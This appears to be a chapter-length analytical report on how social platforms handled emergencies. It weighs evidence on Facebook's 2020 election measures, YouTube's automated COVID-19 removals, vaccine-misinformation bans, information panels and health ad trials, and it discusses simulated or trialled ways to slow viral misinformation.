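In a related trial from the same project, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some volunteers' Facebook feeds. This cut the amount of content they saw from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 percent, but it also cut the share of political news by more than half, and the volunteers knew less about the news. No break-glass measure went nearly that far, so the trial is better evidence of the value of slowing reshares in general than of what Facebook's measures did in 2020.

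Together, the measures probably reduced the spread of false posts between October and early December. Misinformation fell much more than other content, and it rose again when Facebook withdrew the measures. The size of the effect is unknown, but the measures can't explain the whole 90 percent fall, because it began so early. The evidence for individual measures is much weaker. Bandy and Diakopoulos give some reason to think that the NEQ boost reduced daily visits to poor sources, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of its effect on what people saw in their feeds, or of any other single measure's effect.

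### What data would settle the question

Facebook could answer much of this from its own records. Researchers would need to know how many people saw each post, which measures applied to it, and when. Facebook withdrew the NEQ boost in stages, which might have created an accidental experiment. If the percentages recorded for each stage were shares of users, and Facebook chose those users at random, researchers could compare what people with and without the boost saw on the same day. If the percentages were instead the strength of the boost, everyone received the same treatment and this comparison would be impossible.

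Even a trial that splits users at random can understate a measure's effect across the platform. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such trials suit outcomes that people experience independently, whereas social media users affect one another. If a demotion keeps a false post out of Alice's feed, she can't reshare it to Bret, so he sees less misinformation even if he is in the comparison group, and the measured difference between them shrinks. Iyer points out a similar problem in the feed trial, where people with chronological feeds still saw posts that their friends had found through ranked feeds.

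In a future emergency, a company could reduce this problem by introducing a measure in some randomly chosen regions a few days before others. Most pairs of friends would then get the measure at the same time. Nobody would wait long for protection, but even a few days' delay would be hard to justify if the company already had good reason to expect violence.

Companies can estimate the effect of a single measure when they want to. Twitter told January 6 Select Committee staff that reducing the visibility of labelled tweets and hashtags had cut views of them by 40 percent in election week and by about 80 percent by mid-December. The staff's draft doesn't explain how Twitter calculated those figures, so outsiders can't check them.

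Outside researchers have few ways to test Facebook's measures. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that realistic experiments usually need the platform's help, which companies rarely give. Some researchers now run trials without that help, but they still couldn't reproduce the NEQ boost without Facebook's secret scores. Talaga and colleagues used public data to compare reactions to 40 news organizations with reactions to 21 pages for shops, restaurants, sports leagues and the like. Reactions to news fell by 78 percent between 2021 and 2024 while reactions to the other pages rose, so a general loss of interest in Facebook is an unlikely explanation. But public reactions don't show how many people saw a post, and the dataset of link views that Bagchi and colleagues used had not been updated since 2022.

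## How platforms handled COVID-19 information

Facebook's election measures mostly lasted weeks or months, but the COVID-19 pandemic kept platforms in emergency conditions for about three years, long enough for the official advice to change several times. Companies let software delete content without human review, banned many false claims about the virus and vaccines, and displayed official health advice prominently. Some also tried to slow sharing. WhatsApp, for example, limited how often people could forward a message.

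Engagement was a poor guide to health information. *From News Source Sharers to Post Viewers* (Chuai, Zhao and Lenzini, 2025) studied posts on X about 7,273 fact-checked news items from January to September 2020. False posts that contained conspiracy theories drew 40.8 percent more reposts on average than false posts without them. A feed that promotes heavily reposted posts would favour those with conspiracy theories, although feeds may have caused part of the difference by showing those posts to more people.

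### YouTube without its reviewers

Roughly 10,000 people reviewed the videos that YouTube's software flagged. In March 2020 YouTube announced that it was reducing staff in its offices and that software would start removing some videos without human review. It had also let software remove videos without review after the Christchurch attack. In 2020 it did so for about six months.

In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube explained that it chose to remove more videos than its remaining reviewers could check, knowing that some would not break its rules. Limiting removals to what reviewers could check would have kept mistakes rare but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, the company accepted even lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

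YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, its highest quarterly total up to then. The company said this was more than double the previous quarter's total, but Tubefilter (2020) reports that total as 6.1 million, which makes the increase about 87 percent.

Few of these removals seem to have involved claims about COVID-19. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* lists 3.8 million removals for child safety, 3.2 million for spam and 1.7 million for nudity, together about three-quarters of the total. The removal figures therefore show what happens when a platform loses its reviewers, but they are little help in judging how well YouTube dealt with medical falsehoods.

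When YouTube removes a video, the channel usually gets a strike, and repeated strikes can end the channel. During this period, YouTube also stopped giving strikes for videos that software had removed without human review, unless YouTube had very high confidence that the video broke the rules. Mistaken removals were therefore much less likely to lead to the loss of a channel.

### Why appeals don't give the error rate

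Uploaders appealed fewer than 3 percent of the removals. YouTube reinstated 50 percent of the appealed videos, up from 25 percent in the first quarter. MyJoyOnline, citing the Financial Times, put the number of appeals at around 320,000, so YouTube reinstated about 160,000 videos. Appeals had doubled since the first quarter, which implies about 40,000 reinstatements in that quarter. The number of mistakes YouTube acknowledged therefore rose about fourfold, while removals less than doubled.

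Uploaders appealed against about 28 of every 1,000 video removals and won back 14 videos. Neither the low appeal rate nor the 50 percent success rate shows how many removals were wrong, because nobody outside YouTube knows how many of the other 972 videos broke the rules. If all of them did, the error rate was 1.4 percent. If half of them did, it was 50 percent.

People who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone whose videos were removed. A spammer whose software uploads thousands of videos has little reason to defend one of them, while a teacher who has lost a lesson may be sure of winning. That would make the error rate higher among appeals than among all removals. But many people with a good case may not have appealed, especially since most removals no longer brought a strike. Some uploaders may never have noticed the removal, because 42 percent of the removed videos had no views,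 according to Axios. Google, YouTube's owner, had also warned in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* that appeals might take longer.

There is reason to think that the true rate was well above 1.4 percent. YouTube wrote that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. The software probably didn't delete everything it flagged in the spring of 2020, but it would have had to leave nearly all of those videos up to keep the number of mistakes close to 160,000. YouTube could have measured the rate by having people check a random sample of the removals. That sample would still have excluded harmful videos that the software missed, which don't generate appeals either.

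In September 2020 YouTube began bringing reviewers back. Barker and Murphy (2020) reported in the Financial Times that a significant proportion of the removed videos had broken no rules. YouTube's Neal Mohan told the newspaper that the company had expected machines to be less precise and had decided to err on the side of protecting users. He said human judgment mattered most for hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. Reviewers' decisions also train the software, so it misses more corrections the longer they are away.

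### Removing vaccine falsehoods from Facebook

Facebook took down Stop Mandatory Vaccination, one of its largest antivaccine pages, on 18 November 2020. On 3 December, as the first vaccines were arriving, it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and accounts that repeatedly posted them. On 8 February 2021 it extended the ban to false claims about vaccines in general.

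In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023), Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues tested whether these removals worked. They identified 114 antivaccine and 102 provaccine pages, along with 92 antivaccine and 8 provaccine groups, all public and in English. Only administrators can post on a page, but any member can post in a group. The data came from CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that let outsiders count posts and reactions.

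The study is an interrupted time series with a comparison group. For each measure, the researchers fitted a statistical model to weekly data from the year before 15 November 2020. The model predicts each week's value from earlier weeks and its own recent errors. The researchers ran it forward 1,000 times to simulate what might have happened without the new policy, then compared the simulations' average with the real figures up to 28 February 2022. A ratio of 1 means the real figure matched the projection, and 0.5 means it was half as high. Provaccine pages and groups served as the comparison because news about vaccines would affect them too, but the policy did not target them.

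| Measure | Antivaccine: ratio to projection (95% interval) | Provaccine: ratio to projection (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on pages | 0.49 (0.45–0.53) | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) |
| Posts in groups | 0.32 (0.27–0.38) | 1.15 (0.92–1.45) |
| Engagement on pages | 0.73 (0.28–1.90) | 0.78 (0.69–0.88) |
| Engagement in groups | 1.33 (1.05–1.69) | 1.09 (0.97–1.23) |

By the end of the study, Facebook had removed 37 of the 114 antivaccine pages, but also 12 of the 102 provaccine ones. Antivaccine pages published 51 percent fewer posts than projected, nearly twice the 28 percent shortfall on provaccine pages. Since posts on provaccine pages also fell, the policy can't be credited with the whole drop on antivaccine pages.

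Engagement on antivaccine pages showed no significant change, but the interval of 0.28 to 1.90 is compatible with anything from a 72 percent fall to a 90 percent rise, so this result does not establish that engagement was unaffected. In antivaccine groups, engagement was a third higher than projected. That rise was not significantly larger than the one in provaccine groups, of which there were only eight.

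Fewer posts drew as much engagement, so engagement per post rose. Roughly dividing the ratios suggests that the average post drew about one and a half times the projected reactions on antivaccine pages and about four times in antivaccine groups. For example, a group projected to publish 100 posts with 10 reactions each would instead publish 32 with about 42 each. If people come to the group to read about vaccine injuries and find fewer posts, they may react more to the ones that are left.

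An earlier version of the research, summarized in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Facebook's Vaccine Misinformation Content Removal Policies* (2022), reported that engagement on antivaccine pages fell to 23 percent of its former level, then recovered within about six months. The final paper averages over 15 months, which would hide such a fall and recovery. This matters for a company in an emergency, because reducing engagement with antivaccine pages for even a few months may be worthwhile at the start of a vaccination campaign.

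### Why the audience stayed

Broniatowski and colleagues blame Facebook's structure. Antivaccine pages linked to one another, so when Facebook removed one page, its followers could find another. Those links fell to 30 percent of the projected level, but the remaining pages still formed a single connected network. Groups and pages also posted the same web address within 33 seconds of each other, a sign of coordination, so if Facebook deleted one copy, others remained. Such coordination fell to 41 percent of the projected level, and new groups then replaced some of the broken connections. The feed also promoted posts that drew reactions, whoever wrote them.

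Users also followed the material to platforms that moderate less, and links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab became about three times as common. A larger share of the posts that stayed on Facebook's antivaccine pages described severe side effects of the COVID-19 vaccines. Fact-checkers had not yet examined many of these new stories, so a list of banned claims was of little use.

This explanation fits the evidence better for pages and groups than for the feed. After Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions in its ranking in September 2020, their share on antivaccine pages fell by about half while other reactions increased. The researchers think users were working around the change. But people may have clicked a sad face because they were reading about deaths, and few would have known how the ranking weighted reactions.

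Limits in CrowdTangle's data also affect the main result. The data covered reactions, not views, so the finding that antivaccine posts became more likely to appear in feeds is an inference. A comment that corrects a post adds as much engagement as one that agrees with it. The data also excluded private groups, and five antivaccine groups switched from public to private during the study. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, which makes a similar study harder now.

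It is harder to know what would have happened without the policy. The projection was based on a year when nobody could get a COVID-19 vaccine. The arrival of vaccines and then mandates may have given opponents more new reasons to post than it gave supporters, so engagement with antivaccine content might have risen far above the projection if Facebook had done nothing. The comparison with provaccine content corrects only for news that affected both sides alike. The study therefore shows that removal didn't reliably bring engagement below its old trend, but not how high engagement would have been without removal.

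### Official sources at the top

Platforms also tried to show people better information. In March 2020 Facebook placed a COVID-19 Information Center at the top of its feed, with links to health authorities. The company later said that it had directed more than 2 billion people to such material through the centre and pop-up messages, and that more than 600 million had clicked. These figures don't show whether people learned anything from the material.

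YouTube relied on information panels, which are boxes with text from outside organizations and a link. Topic panels appear in search results or under videos, whatever opinion a video expresses, so the software only has to recognize the subject. Fact-check panels, which YouTube introduced in the United States in April 2020, address specific claims. Tubefilter's *YouTube Combats COVID-19 Conspiracies With Fact-Checking Panels In Search Results* (2020) gives the example of a search for "COVID and ibuprofen". Above the results, the user would see a summary of a false claim about ibuprofen and deaths from the virus, with a verdict from FactCheck.org. About a dozen publishers supplied the verdicts, and a claim that none of them had checked got no panel.

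In *Use of information panels on YouTube videos containing misinformation*, the fact-checking organization Science Feedback examined 940 videos that fact-checkers had found misleading, on COVID-19, climate change and other topics. Only 37 percent displayed an information panel, and those videos accounted for 15 percent of the views. On average, videos without a panel had more than three times as many views as videos with one. This difference doesn't show that panels reduced views, because they may have been missing from the topics or languages with the largest audiences. Science Feedback knew of no thorough study of whether the panels work.

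In an internal test, Facebook ranked posts about vaccines by trustworthiness instead of expected engagement for more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines. These users saw nearly 12 percent less content with claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and 8 percent more content from authoritative health organizations. MPR News' *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users* (2021), an Associated Press report based on the documents that Frances Haugen copied, describes the test.

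In March 2021, a Facebook employee wrote of proposed changes to the feed, "Is there any reason we wouldn't do this?" Facebook adopted many of the changes about a month later and shelved others, saying it had needed time to consider them. Critics suspected that it was protecting its profits. Although a month is not long for a change to a system with billions of users, US states were vaccinating their most vulnerable residents at the time, and Facebook had changed its feed much faster in the week after the 2020 election.

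Boosting a World Health Organization (WHO) post would also have brought readers to the comments under it, a problem the test didn't address. Facebook's research in February 2021 found that as many as 60 percent of the comments on vaccine posts opposed vaccines or expressed reluctance. One internal memo called the company's ability to detect such comments "bad in English" and almost nonexistent in other languages. Staff suggested closing the comments on all vaccine posts until the software improved. Facebook didn't do so, and on 15 March Mark Zuckerberg announced labels that described vaccines as safe.

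### Audits of YouTube and Amazon

In *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions*, Jung, Juneja and Mitra (2024) collected data to test whether YouTube's default ranking gave users more reliable results than other sort orders. For ten days in early 2023, they ran 12 automated accounts from three cities in the United States and three in South Africa. Each account made 48 searches on topics such as 5G masts and Bill Gates, and sorted the results by relevance (YouTube's default), upload date, view count and rating. The searches returned 915,000 results in total.

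Among the top ten results, 31.55 percent supported misinformation, 36.03 percent opposed it and the rest did neither. The first figure is less alarming than it seems, because the researchers picked eight subjects known for false claims and drew many of their search terms from misleading videos. It also combines results from all four sorting options, three of which users have to select themselves.

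Jung and colleagues also calculated a score that gives more weight to videos ranked higher. In a list of ten, the first video has a weight of 10, the second 9, and so on down to 1. Each video counts as +1 if it supports misinformation, −1 if it opposes it and 0 otherwise. The score is the weighted sum divided by 55, the total of the weights. If one misleading video appears among nine neutral ones, the score is 0.18 when it comes first and 0.02 when it comes last.

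YouTube's default search order scored −0.26 in the United States and −0.21 in South Africa, so it leaned against misinformation in both countries. Sorting by upload date scored 0.09 in both, and sorting by rating scored about 0.15. This is what one would expect if YouTube had improved its main ranking and left the other options alone. After the Christchurch attack, it had gone further and disabled searches for recent uploads. The gap between the two countries was small but very consistent, and South Africans got slightly worse results from the default order, which most people use.

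An audit at one point in time can't show that YouTube's changes caused the better default order. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) comes closer, because it repeated earlier work. The researchers expected less misinformation after YouTube's policy changes, but results on vaccination got worse. They attributed this mainly to changes in the available videos, which were likely given the pandemic. Watching videos that debunked a falsehood reduced the misinformation in later results and recommendations.

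Amazon is a useful comparison because it sells products and had done much less about vaccine claims. Juneja and Mitra (2021), in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, ran 48 vaccine-related searches on each of 15 days without logging in and collected 36,000 results, mostly about older vaccines such as those for measles and HPV. Of the results, 10.47 percent promoted misinformation and 8.99 percent debunked it. The default order showed many misleading products, while sorting by "newest arrivals" showed many debunking ones, the opposite of the pattern on YouTube.

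Customers' ratings may explain some of that. *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020), a second audit of Amazon, found that the position of misleading items correlated with ratings and reviews. People who buy a book against vaccination mostly want one, so they may well give it five stars. Its rating is then a fair measure of buyers' satisfaction but a bad guide to its accuracy.

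Amazon's recommendations also changed with the user's behaviour. When Juneja and Mitra's automated accounts clicked on misleading products, their homepages filled with more of them. Clicking had a stronger effect than adding the product to the shopping cart, so someone who opens a page out of curiosity, or to see what a worried relative has been reading, may get more such suggestions than someone about to buy.

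### Did official messages change what people did?

No trial has isolated the effect of an information panel on vaccination. The closest evidence comes from advertisements, which researchers can show in some places and not others. Those results apply only roughly to panels, because a panel appears to people who have already searched for the subject, while an advertisement appears unrequested.

In the most encouraging trial, doctors and nurses recorded 20-second videos before Thanksgiving and Christmas 2020 asking people to stay at home. Breza, Stanford and colleagues randomly assigned counties to heavy or light advertising of the videos on Facebook (*Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, 2021). The ads reached about 12 million users at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas. In the three days before each holiday, people in the heavily targeted counties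 cut their travel by about one percentage point more than people in the other counties. COVID-19 infections were afterwards 3.5 percent lower in the targeted zip codes (confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2 percent).

The share of people who left home on the holiday itself didn't change, so it is not entirely clear why infections fell. Shorter journeys may have meant fewer gatherings between distant households. Still, the researchers measured infections instead of asking people what they believed, and the areas did not differ before the campaign.

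The largest body of evidence on vaccination measured beliefs. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) combined 819 randomized experiments by 174 health organizations on Facebook and Instagram. The campaigns cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. On average, they raised the share of favourable survey answers by 0.55 percentage points, from 55.7 percent. They raised the share of people who knew how to get a vaccine by 1.23 points, but had no significant average effect on willingness to get one.

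Athey and colleagues estimated that each additional vaccination cost $5.68. They had no vaccination records for the people who saw the advertisements, so they divided the cost of changing one answer, $3.41, by 0.6, the approximate correlation between favourable answers and vaccination rates across US counties. This assumes that people whose answers change after an advertisement will behave like people who already gave those answers. The researchers say they couldn't test this assumption, and the lack of an effect on willingness gives some reason to doubt it.

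Two trials counted vaccinations. In *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) spent nearly $100,000 in October 2021 to show YouTube users clips of Donald Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. They randomly chose 1,014 counties from those with low vaccination rates and estimated about 103 extra vaccinations per county, or roughly one per dollar. But the standard error was 79. They reported a one-tailed P value of 0.097, meaning that if the campaign had no effect, chance would produce an increase at least this large about one time in ten. A test that also allowed for a decrease would give about 0.19. The result was also no longer significant when they used vaccination rates instead of counts and gave larger counties more weight.

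*The impact of large-scale social media advertising campaigns on COVID-19 vaccination*, by Ho, Breza and colleagues, reports another trial of videos from doctors and nurses, this time in the United States and France in the winter of 2021–22. The videos reached more than 29 million Facebook users and had no detectable effect on vaccination. In the US counties where people saw the videos directly, the trial ruled out an increase in new first doses of more than about 5.5 percent. People watched the videos, but only 0.6 percent of the American viewers clicked through to the website, and five visitors signed up to encourage others.

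Timing probably explains much of the difference between this trial and the holiday campaign. In November 2020 many people hadn't decided whether to travel, and staying at home for a weekend was easy to understand. By the winter of 2021–22 anyone in either country who was open to a vaccine had been able to get one for months. Promoting official advice seems to work best early, while people are still making up their minds, although that is also when officials know least.

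### When the officials were wrong

A company that promotes health agencies and deletes content that contradicts them is using agreement with the agencies as another proxy, because it can't check claims about virology itself. This works most of the time because agencies are usually right about established facts. But in a new epidemic, they have to give advice before the evidence is in, and agreement with them may no longer indicate that a claim is accurate.

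Health authorities disagreed about masks early in the pandemic. In late February 2020 the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect ordinary people and that health workers needed them. On 3 April the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings in public. The WHO did not advise governments to encourage widespread use until 5 June. Between those dates, a person who said that everyone should wear a mask agreed with the CDC but went beyond the WHO's advice. YouTube's policy banned medical claims about COVID-19 that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities, but did not clearly cover cases in which the two disagreed.

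The WHO's statements about airborne spread were a worse failure because the WHO made them with such certainty. On 28 March 2020 it stated as "FACT" on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. Some scientists already disagreed, and in July more than 200 scientists publicly urged health agencies to recognize the risk. In 2021 the WHO revised its public guidance to say that the virus could spread through small particles that stay in indoor air. People who followed the original post might have washed their hands carefully but seen no reason to open their windows.

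It is hard to say how much platforms added to that damage. There is little evidence that they deleted many posts about masks or ventilation, and they may not have enforced every word of their policies. But any link they placed at the top of a feed led to the official advice of the day. If a message can persuade people to take a useful precaution, as Breza and colleagues found, it can presumably also persuade them to skip one.

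Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and others, the company added the claim to the list of falsehoods it would delete. It took the claim off the list three and a half months later, on 26 May, citing new investigations into the origin of the virus. Earlier that day, President Biden had ordered US intelligence agencies to look into the question again.

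Part of the trouble was that "man-made" could mean that a government built the virus as a weapon, that scientists altered a virus for research, or even that an unaltered virus escaped from a laboratory, though such a virus wouldn't be man-made. A US intelligence report that Jung and colleagues used to label videos rejected the weapon theory but treated both a natural origin and a laboratory leak as plausible. A moderator with a short list and thousands of posts to review could easily confuse these claims.

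Jung and colleagues were careful not to count a video as misinformation just because it discussed a lab leak. For most other topics, their standard was Google's own policy, which it had developed with the WHO. That was a reasonable choice by 2023, but an audit using the same method in April 2020 would have marked a video as misleading for saying that the virus was airborne, and would have given YouTube a better score for making it harder to find.

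Mistakenly removing a video does more harm than mistakenly adding an information panel to it. If a panel contradicts a video that later proves right, viewers can still watch the video, and the company can correct the panel for everyone in a day. If the company removes the video, viewers lose its whole argument along with the supposed error, and scientists who doubt the official position lose one way to find each other. This is a good reason to reserve removal for dangerous claims that have been well tested and found false, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the disease, and to use weaker measures while the evidence is still changing.

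### The argument over removal

Platforms had practical reasons to follow health agencies. A company with billions of users needs a rule that thousands of moderators can apply the same way, and neither its executives nor its moderators can assess a study of viral particles. Agencies publish their reasoning and can correct it, as the CDC did with masks. Many of the claims that platforms removed were false, such as that 5G masts spread the virus or that vaccines contained microchips. Waiting for certainty would also have let such claims spread while people were deciding whether to take a vaccine.

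Critics object that the rule stops the people most likely to notice an official mistake from pointing it out. The airborne case strongly supports this objection. They also say that a private company's decision to remove content can become government censorship if officials are behind it. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that senior Biden administration officials had pressed Meta for months in 2021 to remove certain COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not speaking out sooner, but acknowledged that the decisions had been Meta's own. The White House replied that it had encouraged responsible action to protect public health.

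US courts have not settled whether federal officials' pressure on platforms amounted to coercion rather than persuasion. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024), two states and five social media users argued that officials had unlawfully pushed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they had no standing to sue, because they hadn't shown that the officials were likely to cause them further harm. It therefore didn't decide whether the pressure was lawful.

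The objection is strongest against removal and much weaker against promotion, since a link to the WHO's website doesn't silence anyone. Changing the order of a feed falls in between, because a demoted post stays up but fewer people see it. Facebook's test of ranking by trustworthiness suggests that a company can reduce exposure to debunked claims without deleting them, though the reduction was modest and the test didn't measure whether people believed the claims.

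### How the companies reversed their policies

Twitter stopped enforcing its policy on misleading COVID-19 information in November 2022, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought the company. Meta had a list of about 80 claims that it would remove, and it asked its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that it funds, whether to keep removing them. In April 2023 the board advised Meta to review every claim on the list while the global emergency lasted. The WHO declared the emergency over in May, and in June Meta ended the rules in countries that no longer considered COVID-19 an emergency.

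Meta came closer than the other companies to ending an override properly, because its decision was triggered by an outside event and applied country by country. Later changes had more to do with politics. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and said it had been removing too much content. By then YouTube had also dropped its separate rules on COVID-19.

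In September 2025, YouTube said it would let people return after banning their accounts over content about the pandemic or the 2020 election (The New York Times, 2025). It announced this in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee, which had been investigating the company. The change did not mean that YouTube now accepted the banned claims. The programme opened the following month and let former creators apply to start a new channel, but did not restore their old one.

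In the spring of 2020, YouTube did not issue strikes for most automated removals because it knew its software might be wrong. It made no similar allowance for possible errors by health agencies, and some of its bans stayed in place after the rules behind them had ended.

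## Simulations and trials of slowing the spread

Removing a claim, or ranking official advice above it, requires someone to judge what is true. Early in an emergency nobody may be able to do that, so measures that slow doubtful posts without ruling on them would help. Researchers have simulated several such measures and run trials of messages that remind people to think about accuracy. They have also measured what happens after volunteers on X attach a correction to a post, which requires the volunteers, rather than the company, to judge what is true.

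### Requiring replies before promoting a post

X ranks posts by a weighted sum, so one kind of reaction can make up for the lack of another. A post that few people will answer can still rank high if enough people will like or retweet it. Li and Gao call likes and retweets quick reactions because they take one click, and they call replies and quote posts (reposts with a comment added) considered reactions.

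They tested the idea on 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election. They labelled tweets as low-credibility or high-credibility by checking their links against a list of unreliable sites and a list of mainstream news outlets. About 2 percent of the tweets could be labelled this way. They then compared tweets with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0 percent of the engagement other than likes for low-credibility tweets and 46.4 percent for high-credibility ones.

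Li and Gao then built a small version of X's ranking system and ran 5,000 labelled tweets through it under different rules. Changing the weights worked poorly. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74.3 percent shifted exposure towards low-credibility tweets. Counting only replies and quotes achieved 6.9 percent of the improvement from Li and Gao's own rule, and the weights X published in August 2026 made no significant difference.

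Their rule keeps the weighted sum but multiplies it by a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

adjusted score = weighted sum × gate

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(considered part − threshold) / width))

The considered part is the portion of the weighted sum that comes from predicted replies and quotes. The gate is 0.5 when that part equals the threshold, close to 1 when it is well above, and close to 0 when it is well below. The width sets how sharply the gate rises from 0 to 1.

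With the threshold at 1, the low-credibility tweets' share of exposure fell by 5.0 percent, and at 2 it fell by 8.1 percent. Expected engagement per exposure rose in the simulation, by 17 percent at the lower threshold and 37 percent at the higher one. One reason engagement didn't fall is that the rule changes so little at the top of the feed. At least 98 percent of the highest-scoring fifth of tweets stayed the same, so a rumour already near the top would probably remain there.

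The low-credibility tweets also averaged only about a third as many impressions as the high-credibility ones. The advantage Li and Gao describe is relative to what those tweets would get if X required considered reactions, so that requirement would extend a lead mainstream outlets already had.

A reply probably doesn't show much thought during a panic. Someone who reads an evacuation notice and retweets it to neighbours may have thought harder than someone who types "where??" under a rumour. In the invented wildfire example, residents were twice as likely to reply to the rumour as to the evacuation notice, because the notice left little to discuss. If X set the threshold at 0.04 and the width at 0.01, the notice's score would drop from 0.057 to 0.012, and the rumour's from 0.164 to 0.132. The rumour's score would then be about eleven times the notice's, up from about three times.

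Li and Gao's own checks support this doubt. A language model rated the claims in 400 of the labelled tweets, and the gate moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the others. Tweets with a public correction also drew a smaller share of quick reactions than similar tweets without one. Li and Gao therefore don't present the gate as a detector of false claims. They got better results by adding a weak signal from a program that assesses the text, but that program was trained on election tweets, which would not cover a fire that started an hour ago.

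### Simulating a circuit breaker

Facebook didn't publish the effect of its virality circuit breaker, which slowed fast-rising links to little-known sites. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) studied Twitter during the same election in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, which gives the best-known estimate of what such a rule could do on a larger scale.

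Dozens of analysts had identified 430 false or misleading stories as they spread. The researchers picked out the bursts of activity around these stories and kept the 454 that their model could reproduce, with about 10 million posts in all. The model works in steps of five minutes. It tracks a hidden quantity called virality, which rises with the number of followers of the people who have just posted and decays as a story gets old. Virality then determines how many posts to expect in the next step:

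expected posts = e^(a + b × virality)

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated a and b separately for each burst. They then reran the bursts with different measures in place.

| Simulated measure | Median fall in posts |
|---|---|
| Removing every matching post after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Removing every matching post after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Cutting virality by 10 percent after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Prompts that cut everyone's sharing by 10 percent | 26.4% |
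| Banning verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination of measures | 53.3% |

The combination applied the circuit breaker to only 5 percent of content, after two hours, and removed a fifth of that content two hours later. It also included the prompts, a three-strikes rule for verified and very large accounts, and the bans that Twitter had imposed by early 2021. Much of the benefit therefore came from measures other than the circuit breaker. Some of these, such as the three-strikes rule, can't be expected to help within hours if a platform introduces them only after an earthquake.

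In the model, a 10 percent slowdown works almost as well as deleting everything because the cut is larger than it sounds. The model applies it again at every five-minute step, and virality is in an exponent. If b × virality equals 5, for example, a single 10 percent cut reduces the expected posts by 39 percent. Nobody knows how far a company would have to demote a post in a real feed to get the same result.

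A more recent simulation makes small slowdowns look less promising. In *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026), hiding 95 percent of conspiracy posts reduced their spread by about 82 percent, but hiding a small share did much less because people kept seeing the posts that remained. The two models make different assumptions about how people pick up a story, and neither team could test its results on a real platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledged this and added that Twitter may already have been using some of the measures they simulated.

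The Twitter model's largest omission for emergencies is that it contains only misleading stories. True stories would also trigger a real circuit breaker, and the 45 percent reduction comes without an estimate of how many genuine warnings would arrive late.

### WhatsApp's limit on forwarding

WhatsApp encrypts its users' messages and can't read them, but its app can count how often people have forwarded one. In April 2020, WhatsApp limited messages that had already passed through five or more forwards to one chat at a time, down from five. Later that month it said that the number of such messages had fallen by 70 percent.

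If everyone who receives a message forwards it to five people, the fifth round produces 3,125 new copies, compared with one if everyone forwards it to one person. Real forwarding limits are looser, since one chat can be a group with hundreds of members, and a determined sender can repeat the forward or paste the text into a new message. The limits still add effort and delay at each step.

The company's figure counts messages of every kind, including jokes, prayers and sound medical advice. It also doesn't show that fewer people believed something false. Suppose a woman would have received the same rumour about a cure from four relatives and now receives it from one. Forwards to her have fallen by 75 percent, but she has still read the rumour. She might find it less convincing without the repetition, but a count of forwards doesn't measure that.

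### Asking people to think about accuracy

A prompt leaves the decision to the user. In the pandemic's first months, *Why do People Share Misinformation during the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2020) noted that researchers had tested these nudges on harmless falsehoods such as celebrity gossip, but not on crises that affected the participants.

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the first trials on COVID-19 misinformation, run in March 2020. The researchers asked 856 American adults how likely they would be to share each of 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus. Half the participants first rated the accuracy of a single unrelated headline. The other half were barely more willing to share true headlines than false ones, with a gap of 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for those who had done the rating.

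The researchers accurately reported that the prompt nearly tripled people's ability to distinguish true from false headlines when sharing, but that ability was close to zero without the prompt. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the trial with 701 people and found no effect. After they added 882 more, the gap between sharing true and false headlines was 0.14 with the prompt and 0.10 without it. This improvement was significant but less than half the original one. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* describes the usual effects of these prompts as "small to very small".

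These participants were all answering survey questions. Pennycook and colleagues argued that their result should carry over to real sharing, and cited an earlier experiment in which similar messages improved the quality of the political news people shared on Twitter. It is less clear how long the effect lasts and whether it fades as people get used to the prompts, which Pennycook and Rand (2022) listed among the open questions in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*. People would at least be less used to a prompt that appeared only in emergencies.

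The more serious difficulty is that the prompts seem to work by making people consult what they already believe. In the 2020 trial, the prompt's effect on each headline correlated strongly (0.76) with how accurate other participants had judged that headline to be. This helps when people's beliefs are roughly right, as they often were about vitamin cures, but twenty minutes after an explosion people may have no relevant beliefs to consult. A prompt could then make them hesitate over a true warning that sounds unlikely, yet not stop them from sharing a false but plausible name for the attacker.

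### How much Community Notes reduce sharing

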